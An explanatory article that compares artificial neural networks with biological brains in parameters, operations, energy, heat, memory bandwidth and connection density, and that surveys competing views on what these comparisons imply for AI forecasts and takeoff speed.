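# Comparing artificial neural networks with biological brains: parameters, energy, heat, transmission delay and connection density

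## How brains and artificial networks are described in the same units

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Its design is loosely based on the brain, and partly for that reason engineers, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters often describe brains and machines in the same terms, such as number of connections, operations per second and watts. These descriptions can lead to claims of brain-equivalence, meaning that a machine matches a human brain in some stated respect. Any such claim depends on which part of the machine one pairs with which part of the brain.

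### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron, or nerve cell, has pumps in its membrane that keep potassium concentrated inside the cell and sodium outside it, and the resulting resting voltage is often about −60 millivolts (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*). Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. Each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage, and these changes add together. If their sum crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an all-or-nothing electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, down a fibre called the axon.

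The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next cell. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse is called a synaptic event. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with activity, which is a large part of how brains learn. According to Chiel and colleagues, a neuron in the cognitive areas receives inputs from about 10,000 others. Some of these are almost always active, so the cell stays just short of firing.

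An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and drops nearly everything else. It takes inputs x₁ to xₙ and computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where each w is a weight, b is an adjustable offset, and f is a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Multiplying one input by its weight and adding the result to the running sum is a multiply-accumulate.

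A layer is a set of units that all receive the same inputs. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units has 100 million weights and performs 100 million multiply-accumulates each time it runs. Engineers usually count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so this layer performs 200 million FLOP per run. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

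The formula leads to the usual pairing, in which a unit stands for a neuron, its output for the neuron's firing rate, a weight for a synapse, and a multiply-accumulate for a synaptic event.

This pairing is a convention. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses it in *More than MACs* but calls it "undoubtedly reductive", since a synapse releases its transmitter over time and with some randomness, while a multiplication takes two numbers and returns a third. Chiel and colleagues list other features the artificial unit leaves out, including changes in synaptic strength that last only 10 to 100 milliseconds, transmitters that drift to receptors on distant cells, and the shape of the neuron, which lets separate branches process inputs locally. One could just as well pair a neuron with a small network, or a synapse with several parameters.

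A synaptic event requires a spike, whereas ordinary matrix hardware carries out a multiplication even when the input is zero. If a network had as many weights as the brain has synapses and ran 100 times a second, it would perform 100 multiply-accumulates per weight per second, while the average synapse in a brain handles about one event per second. The network would perform about 100 times as many operations as the brain with the same number of connections.

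### Training, inference and memory

Training sets the parameters. The network processes examples, and an algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the outputs and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Inference is the use of the network afterwards, normally with the weights fixed. Training takes far more computation than a single inference. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture.

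Brains do not separate training from use. Olin-Ammentorp notes that they can absorb new information and apply it at once. FLOP/s estimates for the brain cover the computation needed to run a system, not to create it. Carlsmith, for example, finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance.

FLOP/s is also only one measure of a computer's performance. Carlsmith stresses that memory and data movement matter just as much, because arithmetic units sit idle when the numbers they need have not arrived. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do the arithmetic of neural networks. It typically keeps most of a large model's weights in memory chips beside the processor and fetches them as needed. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from those chips per second. NVIDIA, whose Rubin GPU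 is the example from here on, describes the phase in which a language model generates text as fundamentally limited by the memory subsystem.

A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes and reads 19.2 terabytes per second, so one pass through its whole memory takes 15 milliseconds. If one-byte weights fill that memory and each is used once per pass, the multiplications take about 33 microseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 15 milliseconds.

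The standard remedy is batching, in which the processor handles many users' inputs together so that each weight it fetches is used in many multiplications. On these figures, the processor would need to handle roughly 450 inputs at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. A brain has no separate fetching step, because the synapse that stores a connection's strength also applies it.

### Baseline figures

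Most of the brain figures below come from Olin-Ammentorp, who collected them from the neuroscience literature. The synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, and so is everything computed from it. Dividing it by the number of neurons gives about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron, so the 10,000 inputs per neuron that Chiel and colleagues report for cognitive areas are near the top of the range.

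The mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second is low by older standards. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, comparing nerve cells with relays and vacuum tubes, put the usual average nearer 20. The figures for brain volume and signal speed along axons are rounded textbook values. Signal speed varies a great deal between axons, mostly with their thickness and with myelin, the fatty wrapping that speeds transmission.

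A chip's operations figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses to write each number. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 for 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 for 4-bit. These are "dense" figures, which assume that the chip skips no zeros. The company's headline figure of 50 × 10^15 is "sparse" and relies on skipping some of them. The 8-bit dense figure is a reasonable middle choice.

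Bandwidth has moved around. NVIDIA's product page gives 19.2 terabytes per second, while the preliminary datasheet that NVIDIA issued in June 2026 gave 22.

The power figure is even less certain. One performance comparison in that datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites unofficial reports of a final rating of 2,300 watts. Neither figure includes the equipment around the chip. The eight-GPU server described in NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* draws about 24 kilowatts, or 3,000 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs works out at 2,500 watts per GPU, using software that runs the chips at more energy-efficient settings.

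The processor consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, each about as large as the manufacturing process allows. Each die is around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range or variants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain: neurons | 86 billion | – | Olin-Ammentorp |
| Brain: synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | – | Olin-Ammentorp |
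| Brain: mean firing rate | about 1 per second | 0.7 in the source; older estimates near 20 | Olin-Ammentorp; McCulloch |
| Brain: synaptic events per second | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.7 to 7 × 10^14 at 0.7 spikes per second | synapses × firing rate |
| Brain: power | 20 W | – | Olin-Ammentorp; Chiel and colleagues |
| Brain: volume | 1.3 litres | roughly 1.1 to 1.5 | textbook value |
| Brain: axon speed | 1 to 10 m/s for many fibres | below 1 to about 100 m/s | textbook value |
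| Rubin GPU: operations per second | 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit, dense) | 4 × 10^15 (16-bit) to 35 × 10^15 (4-bit), both dense | NVIDIA |
| Rubin GPU: memory | 288 GB | – | NVIDIA |
| Rubin GPU: memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 22 TB/s in the June datasheet | NVIDIA; NVIDIA |
| Rubin GPU: power, chip and its memory | 1,800 W | up to 2,300 W | NVIDIA; Tom's Hardware |
| Rubin GPU: power with its share of the server | 3,000 W | 2,500 W in the 100 MW plan | NVIDIA; NVIDIA |
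| Rubin GPU: transistors | 336 billion | – | NVIDIA |
| Rubin GPU: die area | 1,600 mm² | approximate | HWCooling |

### Von Neumann's comparison

The best-known early comparison of this kind is John von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Von Neumann pioneered the architecture that most computers still use, as Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* notes. He wrote the text as notes for the Silliman lectures at Yale but died in early 1957 before he could give them, according to *Of Brains and Computers* (2022).

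Von Neumann took the neuron as the brain's "active organ" and the vacuum tube or transistor as the computer's, and compared them one quantity at a time. After a spike, a neuron needs about 15 milliseconds before it can respond normally again, while tubes and transistors of the 1950s needed 0.1 to 1 microsecond.

He estimated that the brain held some 10^10 neurons in about a litre, or 10^-7 cubic centimetres each, while a few thousand transistors filled one or more cubic feet, or 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each. He put the brain's power at about 10 watts, or 10^-9 watts per neuron, compared with a tenth of a watt for an economical transistor and 5 to 10 watts for a tube. He then divided the brain's advantage in size or power by its disadvantage in speed, and found that for equal volume or equal power, brain components could perform about 10^4 times as many actions per second as artificial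 ones.

The same sums give quite different answers with the baseline figures for a brain and a Rubin GPU.

| Comparison | Von Neumann's ratio | Ratio with 2026 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one component | machine ahead by 10^4 to 10^5 | machine ahead by about 10^7 |
| Volume per component | brain ahead by 10^8 to 10^9 | machine ahead by about 3,000 on the bare chip; brain ahead by about 4 for a full rack |
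| Power per component | brain ahead by 10^8 to 10^9 | brain ahead by 20 to 30 |
| Actions per second for equal power | brain ahead by about 10^4 | machine ahead by very roughly 10^5 |

The right-hand column assumes a clock of one to two billion cycles per second, dies a millimetre thick, a rack of 72 GPUs that occupies 1.5 cubic metres, and about a tenth of the transistors switching each cycle. Von Neumann measured volume by how densely people could pack whole assemblies, so the rack is the fairer match to his method. The brain's enormous lead in volume has shrunk to almost nothing when measured against the rack, and has reversed only when measured against the bare chip. The combined figure for equal power now favours the machine. Power per component still favours the brain, though the gap has narrowed by about seven orders of magnitude. The machine was already faster in von Neumann's comparison,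 and its lead in speed is now much larger.

Von Neumann also used his ratios to infer that large brains would do many things at once, while large computers would tend to do things one after another. That contrast has mostly disappeared, since a Rubin GPU running at two billion cycles per second performs about four million 8-bit multiply-accumulates in each cycle. His prediction that artificial machines would have more severe memory requirements has held up better. He expected this because a machine that works in sequence must store its intermediate results. Memory is now a bottleneck for accelerators, although much of the traffic consists of weights rather than intermediate results.

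The bottom row of the table is the least reliable because it counts one transistor switching as equal to one neuron firing. A single multiply-accumulate operation takes many transistors, and a neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires. Von Neumann first described the neuron as something like a simple logic gate, but then said that a cell might have hundreds of synapses and might respond to where pulses arrived on its surface as well as how many there were.

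The brain uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-13 watts per synapse, and a transistor in a Rubin GPU draws about 5 × 10^-9 watts. Counting synapses instead of neurons therefore raises the brain's advantage in power per component from a factor of 20 or 30 to between 27,000 and 270,000.

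## Four views of what the physical comparison shows

Drawing conclusions about AI from neuron or synapse counts requires further premises, and the people who use these counts have supplied quite different ones. Their arguments fall roughly into four views, whose holders mostly agree on the basic counts but disagree about which physical quantities constrain a machine.

### Operation counts are enough

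The simplest view uses very little physics and predicts that strong AI will arrive around the time computers match the brain's processing speed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second. He extrapolated the growth in computing power and forecast strong AI for around 2010, as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure before 2010, but strong AI did not follow.

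Joseph Carlsmith later produced a more careful version for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In his summary of that work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he describes his aim as finding a number of FLOP/s big enough for any cognitive task a human brain can perform.

Joe Carlsmith starts from the idea that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can therefore skip most of the cell's chemistry. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers ordinary signalling between neurons, plus learning. Other mechanisms, such as slower chemical signals and local electric fields, may well matter to thought, but he doubts that they would add much to the total, because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precise. He thinks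 it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Adding a premise about training turns this into a forecast. Training a system means running it many times, so the hardware needed to run it is a guide to the hardware needed to train it. With a trend for the price of computing, one can then estimate when training will become affordable. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 and estimated a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

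Carlsmith makes a weaker claim than people often attribute to him. He compares his project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One can work out how many bricks could replace that much steel, and so be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, though the minimum might be far lower. There is no obvious sense in which some number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge, so he avoids calling any number of FLOP/s equivalent to the brain.

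Carlsmith uses energy only once in his analysis, to put an upper bound on how much computing the brain could be doing given its power budget. Otherwise, on this approach, a machine's power use and volume matter only because someone has to pay for them, since a chip that draws 3,000 watts still performs its operations. This seems right, but a machine needs more than operations, as Carlsmith acknowledges. At 8-bit precision, a single Rubin GPU can already perform more than 17 times as many operations per second as his best guess for the brain, yet its memory can hold only a small fraction of a brain's worth of weights.

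### The brain is near a practical frontier

Jacob Cannell, who has a background in graphics programming and deep learning, thinks physical efficiency matters a great deal. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he is mainly interested in takeoff, the speed at which AI would go from human level to far beyond it.

If the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than the practical physical limit, hardware could still improve by about a factor of a million after machines match the brain. That improvement would take perhaps two decades at the rates of the time, though AI systems working on their own hardware might achieve it much sooner. If the brain is already close to the limit, the hardware of machines that match it will have little room left to improve, and takeoff should be slower.

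His case that the brain is close to the limit goes roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary computers erase information as they work. Erasing a bit turns a minimum amount of energy into heat, known as the Landauer limit, and switching quickly and reliably takes a good deal more than this minimum.
2. Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, and sending a signal down an ordinary wire has a minimum cost of its own. (Critics dispute his figure for this cost.)
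3. A synapse does much more than flip a bit. It stores a weight, multiplies an incoming signal by that weight at a precision of several bits, and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. An analogue device needs a large number of charged particles to reach that precision, so its minimum energy is far above that of a one-bit switch.
4. Given these costs, the brain uses within about a factor of ten of the least energy possible for a machine of its size.
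5. The brain's slowness and bulk make sense on a small energy budget. Running it faster would produce more heat, and shrinking it would leave less surface through which to lose that heat.
6. Chips are approaching the same limits, starting from a different kind of design.

Cannell concludes that human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend of packing more transistors onto each chip. He also expects the hardware to become neuromorphic, meaning that it copies features of the brain such as the placement of memory beside the computing elements.

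Cannell limits the conclusion to "non-exotic, irreversible computers". The argument fails without that qualifier, because a reversible computer avoids erasing information and so can in principle escape the Landauer limit. In a summary included in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he accepts that such machines are possible in theory. He expects them to be much larger and slower, and to accumulate errors that they must eventually use energy to correct.

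The same summary places the brain near the Pareto frontier for "practical 10W computers". A design on a Pareto frontier cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another. The wattage is important here, because a brain could be an excellent 10-watt computer and still tell one very little about what a 10-megawatt computer could do. (Cannell uses 10 watts for the brain, half the baseline figure of 20.)

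Cannell expects AI to be capable and abundant. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model, running as about 1,000 agents on about as many GPUs, in roughly a month for about $1 million. He thinks the world could power billions of such agents. He also thinks a superintelligence would have little advantage in speed of thought over an artificial brain if both ran on the same kind of conventional chip at the same clock rate. This comparison leaves open how much faster than a biological brain both would be.

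The argument is weakest in its step from hardware to takeoff. One commenter under the prize announcement accepted essentially all of Cannell's physical claims but thought they fell far short of ruling out a fast takeoff. Cannell replied that nobody could prove it either way, but he thought his claims weakened the case for a fast takeoff, partly because evolution had as long to optimise the brain's wiring and learning algorithms as it had to optimise its hardware.

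That last inference looks weak. Evolution can do well on energy use, since every animal that wastes energy needs more food, and much less well on abilities that have mattered only recently. Cannell himself grants that brain circuits are probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

### The brain's limits are not a machine's limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks the brain is a poor guide to what machines can do and when they will do it. He sets out the argument in an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others.

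He first argues that biology is wasteful. A neuron must pump thousands of ions across each stretch of its membrane to be ready for the next spike, and he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel. It may be close to 100% efficient, but it has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years, and every cell's metabolism depends on it. General intelligence is far more complicated and far more recent, so he expects its design to leave a lot of room for improvement.

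He also argues from speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and by neuroscientists' rule of thumb, any task a brain completes at the pace of perception takes no more than 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A machine that can do 1,000 steps in sequence can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps, but the reverse is not generally true. So some tasks that take a brain a vast number of operations should take a fast sequential machine far fewer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about precision, since exact components can imitate noisy ones with fewer resources than noisy components need to imitate exact ones.

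From these premises he infers that someone who really understood thinking could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He objects to forecasts like Moravec's for the same reason. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about algorithms, and how much computing a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know almost nothing about the third.

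The asymmetry between sequential and parallel machines is real, but it supports claims about possible minds more than claims about current ones. Today's neural networks are massively parallel programs running on massively parallel chips. To exploit the advantage of sequential machines fully, someone would have to find algorithms for thinking in long chains of steps that each take little computation.

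Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replies that the half-a-million figure comes from treating a synapse as a simple switch. Even if he is right, much of the case against his conclusion still holds, because others have made it without assuming that the brain is inefficient.

In a comment under the prize announcement, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that he thought some of Cannell's energy analysis was wrong but not worth arguing about, since a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. He then imagined growing brains in vats, with tissue exactly as efficient as it is now. These brains could be much larger than a human brain, and presumably smarter, because nobody would have to carry them around. Cooling systems could supply them with liquid at 1°C, whereas a brain in a skull is cooled only by warm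 blood. Warehouses could hold millions of them.

Much the same applies to silicon. In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* adding layers to chips, making bigger wafers, and connecting many moderately fast processors. By Cannell's own figures, signals also travel about a million times faster in electronic wires than in the fastest axons, and Bostrom has since used that difference to calculate how large a machine could grow while still working as a unit. The user habryka put the objection most bluntly in the comments under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, writing that even if Cannell is right about everything, a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory.

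In comments under the prize announcement, Cannell largely agrees with Byrnes about electricity, but maintains that energy efficiency is extremely important for robots and that the world's power supply limits how many power-hungry AIs could exist. He says GPU production was by far the tighter bottleneck at the time. He also objects that brains in vats would take too long to train. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about scale, and whether large, inefficient machines would be enough to transform the world or efficiency would become a limit first.

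Byrnes's argument, if correct, shows that brain efficiency is no obstacle to very capable machines, but it doesn't show whether they will arrive in two years or twenty.

### Architecture is the gap

Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, considered the same energy gap and attributed it to neither biology nor transistors. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that a brain performs about 10^16 synaptic operations per second on a few watts, making it about a billion times more efficient than the digital technology of the time and ten million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine.

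Mead pointed out that a nerve membrane changes its conductance through a large population of channels, much as a transistor relies on a large population of electrons, so membranes do not have a special advantage from working with single molecules. He expected transistor switching to come close to the nervous system's energy efficiency within ten years. But a digital machine used about a million times more energy for an operation than for switching a single transistor.

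Mead split this factor of a million into two smaller factors. A factor of about 100 came from wires, because most of the energy went into charging the connections between transistors. The remaining factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that switched in each operation. Digital designers reduce a transistor's physical behaviour to a 1 or a 0, so they need thousands of transistors to build multiplication out of simple logic. Mead proposed keeping data close to where the machine uses it and using the device's physics to do arithmetic. For example, if currents represent numbers, adding them takes almost no energy, because currents that flow into the same wire sum.

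Cannell argues that if brains were a million times short of the physical limit, chips would not be running out of room to shrink while brains still have an energy advantage. On Mead's account, we would expect this combination anyway, because transistors can approach their limits while the machines built from them waste most of their energy moving data.

Mead predicted that even a mature digital system would need 10 megawatts to match one brain's rate of processing. *Our Technology*, a page from bioengineer Kwabena Boahen's laboratory at Stanford University, says that Mead correctly predicted the ten-million-fold gap between the energy per computer instruction and the energy per synaptic event. His prediction looks less accurate if one counts multiply-accumulates instead of instructions. At peak 8-bit speed, slightly more than one Rubin GPU could do 10^16 multiply-accumulates per second, using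 about 3.4 kilowatts including its share of the server's power.

That peak depends on batching, however. If the chip serves one user and has to fetch each weight anew for every use, the same rate takes about 520 GPUs and up to 1.6 megawatts. So Mead's forecast was wrong by a factor of about 3,000 for a busy data centre, but only about six for a machine with one stream of input.

Olin-Ammentorp bases his version of the view on this difference. He accepts that chips are now close to the brain in energy per operation, and argues that language models already use less energy per word than people do. He thinks the industry is improving multiply-accumulate operations quickly enough without help from biology. The brain's remaining advantages are its huge, energy-efficient memory and its ability to work efficiently on a single stream of input and to learn on the spot.

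A data centre can work around the first two by linking many chips together and batching requests from many users. A robot has one body and one set of sensors, so it has nothing to batch, and it cannot count on unlimited power, cooling or communication bandwidth. Olin-Ammentorp compares large AI systems to airliners, which far outperform birds at moving people across oceans but never took over the carrier pigeon's job of delivering one small parcel, which drones eventually did.

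Boahen wants chips to send fewer signals and make each one carry more information, because longer wires use more energy and stacking transistors to shorten the wires traps heat. According to Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022), he took the idea from dendrites, which respond more strongly to inputs that arrive in order from tip to stem than to inputs in the reverse order. He devised a computer model of a stretch of dendrite that responds only when particular neurons fire in a particular order, so a single response identifies a whole sequence.

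Boahen thinks this technology could eventually let GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, run on a phone. Sanford reports in *Mind in the Machine* that it could cut the number of signals GPT sends by a factor of 400, with a similar saving in energy. These are projections for hardware that did not yet exist. Sanford puts a working chip about a decade away, while Stanford HAI reports Boahen's acknowledgment that it could take as long as quantum computing, which still had no practically useful machine after forty years.

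The conclusion has become narrower over time. In 1990, Mead thought digital machines would stay hopelessly inefficient at the kind of work brains do. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), he still says that moving data wastes energy by a factor of more than 1,000, but he also sees conventional neural-network hardware and brain-inspired hardware converging as engineers build specialised chips that keep data local. Olin-Ammentorp argues that brain-like designs are needed mainly in machines outside data centres. This position is easier to defend, but it has little bearing on when the most capable systems will appear, since companies can run those in data centres.

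### Where the views part

Cannell and the neuromorphic engineers both expect hardware to become more like the brain, but Cannell thinks physics leaves little choice, while Mead thinks engineers have been using good components badly. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both reject Cannell's conclusion about takeoff, and only Yudkowsky needs the brain to be wasteful. It therefore helps to take the disagreements separately:

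- What does a count measure? Carlsmith looks for a number of operations that would be enough. Yudkowsky thinks the number depends on how well the builder understands thinking, and Olin-Ammentorp thinks that operations are no longer the scarce resource.
- How much energy does a unit of work take? Mead found a billionfold gap per operation in 1990. Olin-Ammentorp finds near-parity per operation today and a large gap in the cost of learning, so the choice of unit decides a good deal.
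- How far is the brain from the physical minimum? Yudkowsky's answer is a factor of half a million and Cannell's is about ten, for a machine of the brain's size. They disagree about what a synapse does, and Cannell's critics also disagree with him about what a wire must cost.
- Does heat set the shape of the machine? Cannell uses cooling to explain why the brain is as large as it is, and Boahen sees heat as the obstacle to stacking chips. Byrnes would pump in colder liquid.
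- How much of the gap comes from wiring and the distance between memory and processor, and can engineers close it without imitating the brain?
- What does faster signalling buy? It could allow quicker thought or a much larger system, but Cannell argues that speed costs so much energy that a slow machine with a huge memory is the better use of a fixed power budget.
- Does any of this change a forecast? For Carlsmith and Cotra, physical quantities matter through the cost of computing. Cannell thinks they slow takeoff, Byrnes thinks they hardly matter, and Olin-Ammentorp's argument is more about where AI can run than about when it will arrive.

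## Why a count of parameters does not measure brain-equivalence

The simplest way to compare a neural network with a brain is to divide the network's parameter count by the brain's synapse count. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, a model with N parameters is N/10^14 of a brain. A joke unit, the beepower, equals a billion parameters because a honeybee has roughly a billion synapses in its forebrain. On this scale, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 175 beepower, about the same as a hedgehog, and a human neocortex has about 140,000.

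The synapse counts for animals are very rough. The estimate of one billion for a bee comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons by 7,000 synapses each, and the 7,000 is a figure for human brains. But even with better counts, dividing a model's parameters by an animal's synapses would not measure brain-equivalence, as the division shows when applied to a model whose parameter count is public.

### One model, several fractions of a brain

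Mistral Large 4 is a language model whose weights the French company Mistral AI released for download in October 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. If one parameter counts as one synapse, the model is about 1% of the size of a brain with 10^14 synapses, or 0.1% of the size of one with 10^15.

However, the model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in separate subnetworks called experts, and only a few of these run for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and runs four of them at each step, plus one shared expert that always runs. news.at gives about 52 billion active parameters, citing the model card, while Gerke, in *Large 4*, gives about 49 billion for the preview version. With 52 billion, the model is 0.05% of a brain by the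 smaller synapse count or 0.005% by the larger one. The same model is therefore anywhere from 1% to 0.005% of a brain, a factor of about 200, depending on which parameters and which synapse count are used, and this range doesn't yet account for what a synapse does.

Counting only a model's active parameters leaves out weights that do no work, but most synapses are also idle at any given moment. At one spike per second per neuron, about 5% of the brain's synapses handle an event in any 50 milliseconds, and 0.5% in any 5 milliseconds. The first figure is close to the fraction of its weights that Mistral Large 4 uses per token, but nothing in the brain corresponds to a token, so there is no obviously right length of time over which to count.

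A parameter count also does not measure how much computation a model performs per second. Generating one token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter, or about 10^11 FLOP for Mistral Large 4. At 10 tokens per second, the model performs about 10^12 FLOP/s. A data centre generating 10,000 tokens per second for many users performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, but all those users can share the same parameters, whereas each brain needs its own synapses.

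Artificial networks also reuse weights across positions in a single input, so a parameter count can badly understate the number of connections in a network. In a convolutional network, a common design for processing images, a filter of perhaps nine weights is applied at every position in the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 positions, so nine parameters define about 450,000 connections. A brain cannot reuse a synapse this way and needs separate synapses for different parts of the visual field. Language models also process every token of a text with the same stored parameters, and Mistral Large 4 can take in up to a million tokens at once.

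### What a synapse holds

Even if one could settle how many weights to count, a weight and a synapse store different amounts of information.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. Stronger synapses are larger, so they used size to estimate strength. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block about six micrometres on a side from rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses onto the same dendrite. Two such synapses have the same history of activity on both sides, so they should be about the same size if activity sets their strength precisely.

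The synapses in each pair were nearly identical. Each sat on a spine, a small bulb on the dendrite, whose volume typically varied within a pair by only about 8% of its average. Across the whole sample, the largest bulb was 60 times the size of the smallest. An observer could therefore tell about 26 sizes apart, which is equivalent to 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). This result doesn't depend much on how strict the observer is. The figure of 26 requires correct judgements 69% of the time, and raising that threshold to 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

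Bartol and colleagues present 4.7 bits as a minimum, but it rests on only 17 pairs from three animals, and on size as a stand-in for strength. The precision is also unavailable to any single spike, because a synapse releases its transmitter at random. If each spike has a probability p of causing a release, the number of spikes needed to average the noise down to a relative variation CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

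If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p = 0.1 per spike, averaging its response to a coefficient of variation of 0.083 takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5, it still takes 145 spikes. A chip reads a weight at full precision every time.

Carlsmith collects lower estimates of a synapse's storage, from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, along with a suggestion that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Engineers commonly store a parameter in 4, 8 or 16 bits, though not all of those bits carry useful information. Measured by storage, one parameter could therefore be worth anywhere from a little less than one synapse to 64.

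Synapses also form and disappear. In rodents, up to 15% of spines in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex turn over each day, according to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. A brain can therefore store information in where a synapse grows as well as in how strong it is. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* puts the upper bound on the information stored in a synapse's location at the logarithm of the number of possible targets. With 10,000 possible targets, that would be about 13 bits, nearly three times the figure for synaptic strength. The usable amount may be lower because the brain also has to retrieve the information. But engineers normally fix the wiring of an artificial network before training, so most parameters have no equivalent to this choice of target.

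### One neuron, many units

Treating one neuron as equivalent to one artificial unit causes a similar problem. In 2021 the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single cortical neuron. They fed random patterns of input spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a main type of cortical neuron. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated cell would fire.

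Artificial networks needed five to eight layers to match a simulated neuron. Most of this depth was needed because of one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. Without it, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) was enough. NMDA receptors act slowly, and an expert told Carlsmith that this complicates the relation between a neuron's inputs and its output.

The experiment undermines any confidence that one neuron equals one unit, but it doesn't show that a neuron is a deep network, or that the brain is therefore thousands of times larger than its neuron count suggests. The target was a simulation, its inputs were random, and nobody knows how much of this behaviour a living brain relies on. Imitating the voltages inside a transistor faithfully would also take a great deal of arithmetic, although the computer's operation depends only on whether the transistor is on or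 off.

A complete wiring map has not been enough to reproduce the behavior of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The map has been available since 1986, but Carlsmith reports that as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

### Size and ability

People usually compare models with brains because they want to know what a model can do, but that also depends on training, which a parameter count doesn't measure. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher on most tests, though Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Gopher had trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so the two took roughly the same amount of computation to train. Connection counts are also a poor measure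 of ability in brains, since the number of synapses peaks in early childhood and then falls while a person's abilities keep growing.

Mistral's models are a more recent example. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists the previous large model at 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral Large 4 has about one and a half times as many in total. On a benchmark of multi-step office-style automation, the success rate rose from 6.3% for the previous model to 59.9% for Mistral Large 4, according to company figures that Gerke reports. Mistral presumably changed a good deal besides the size.

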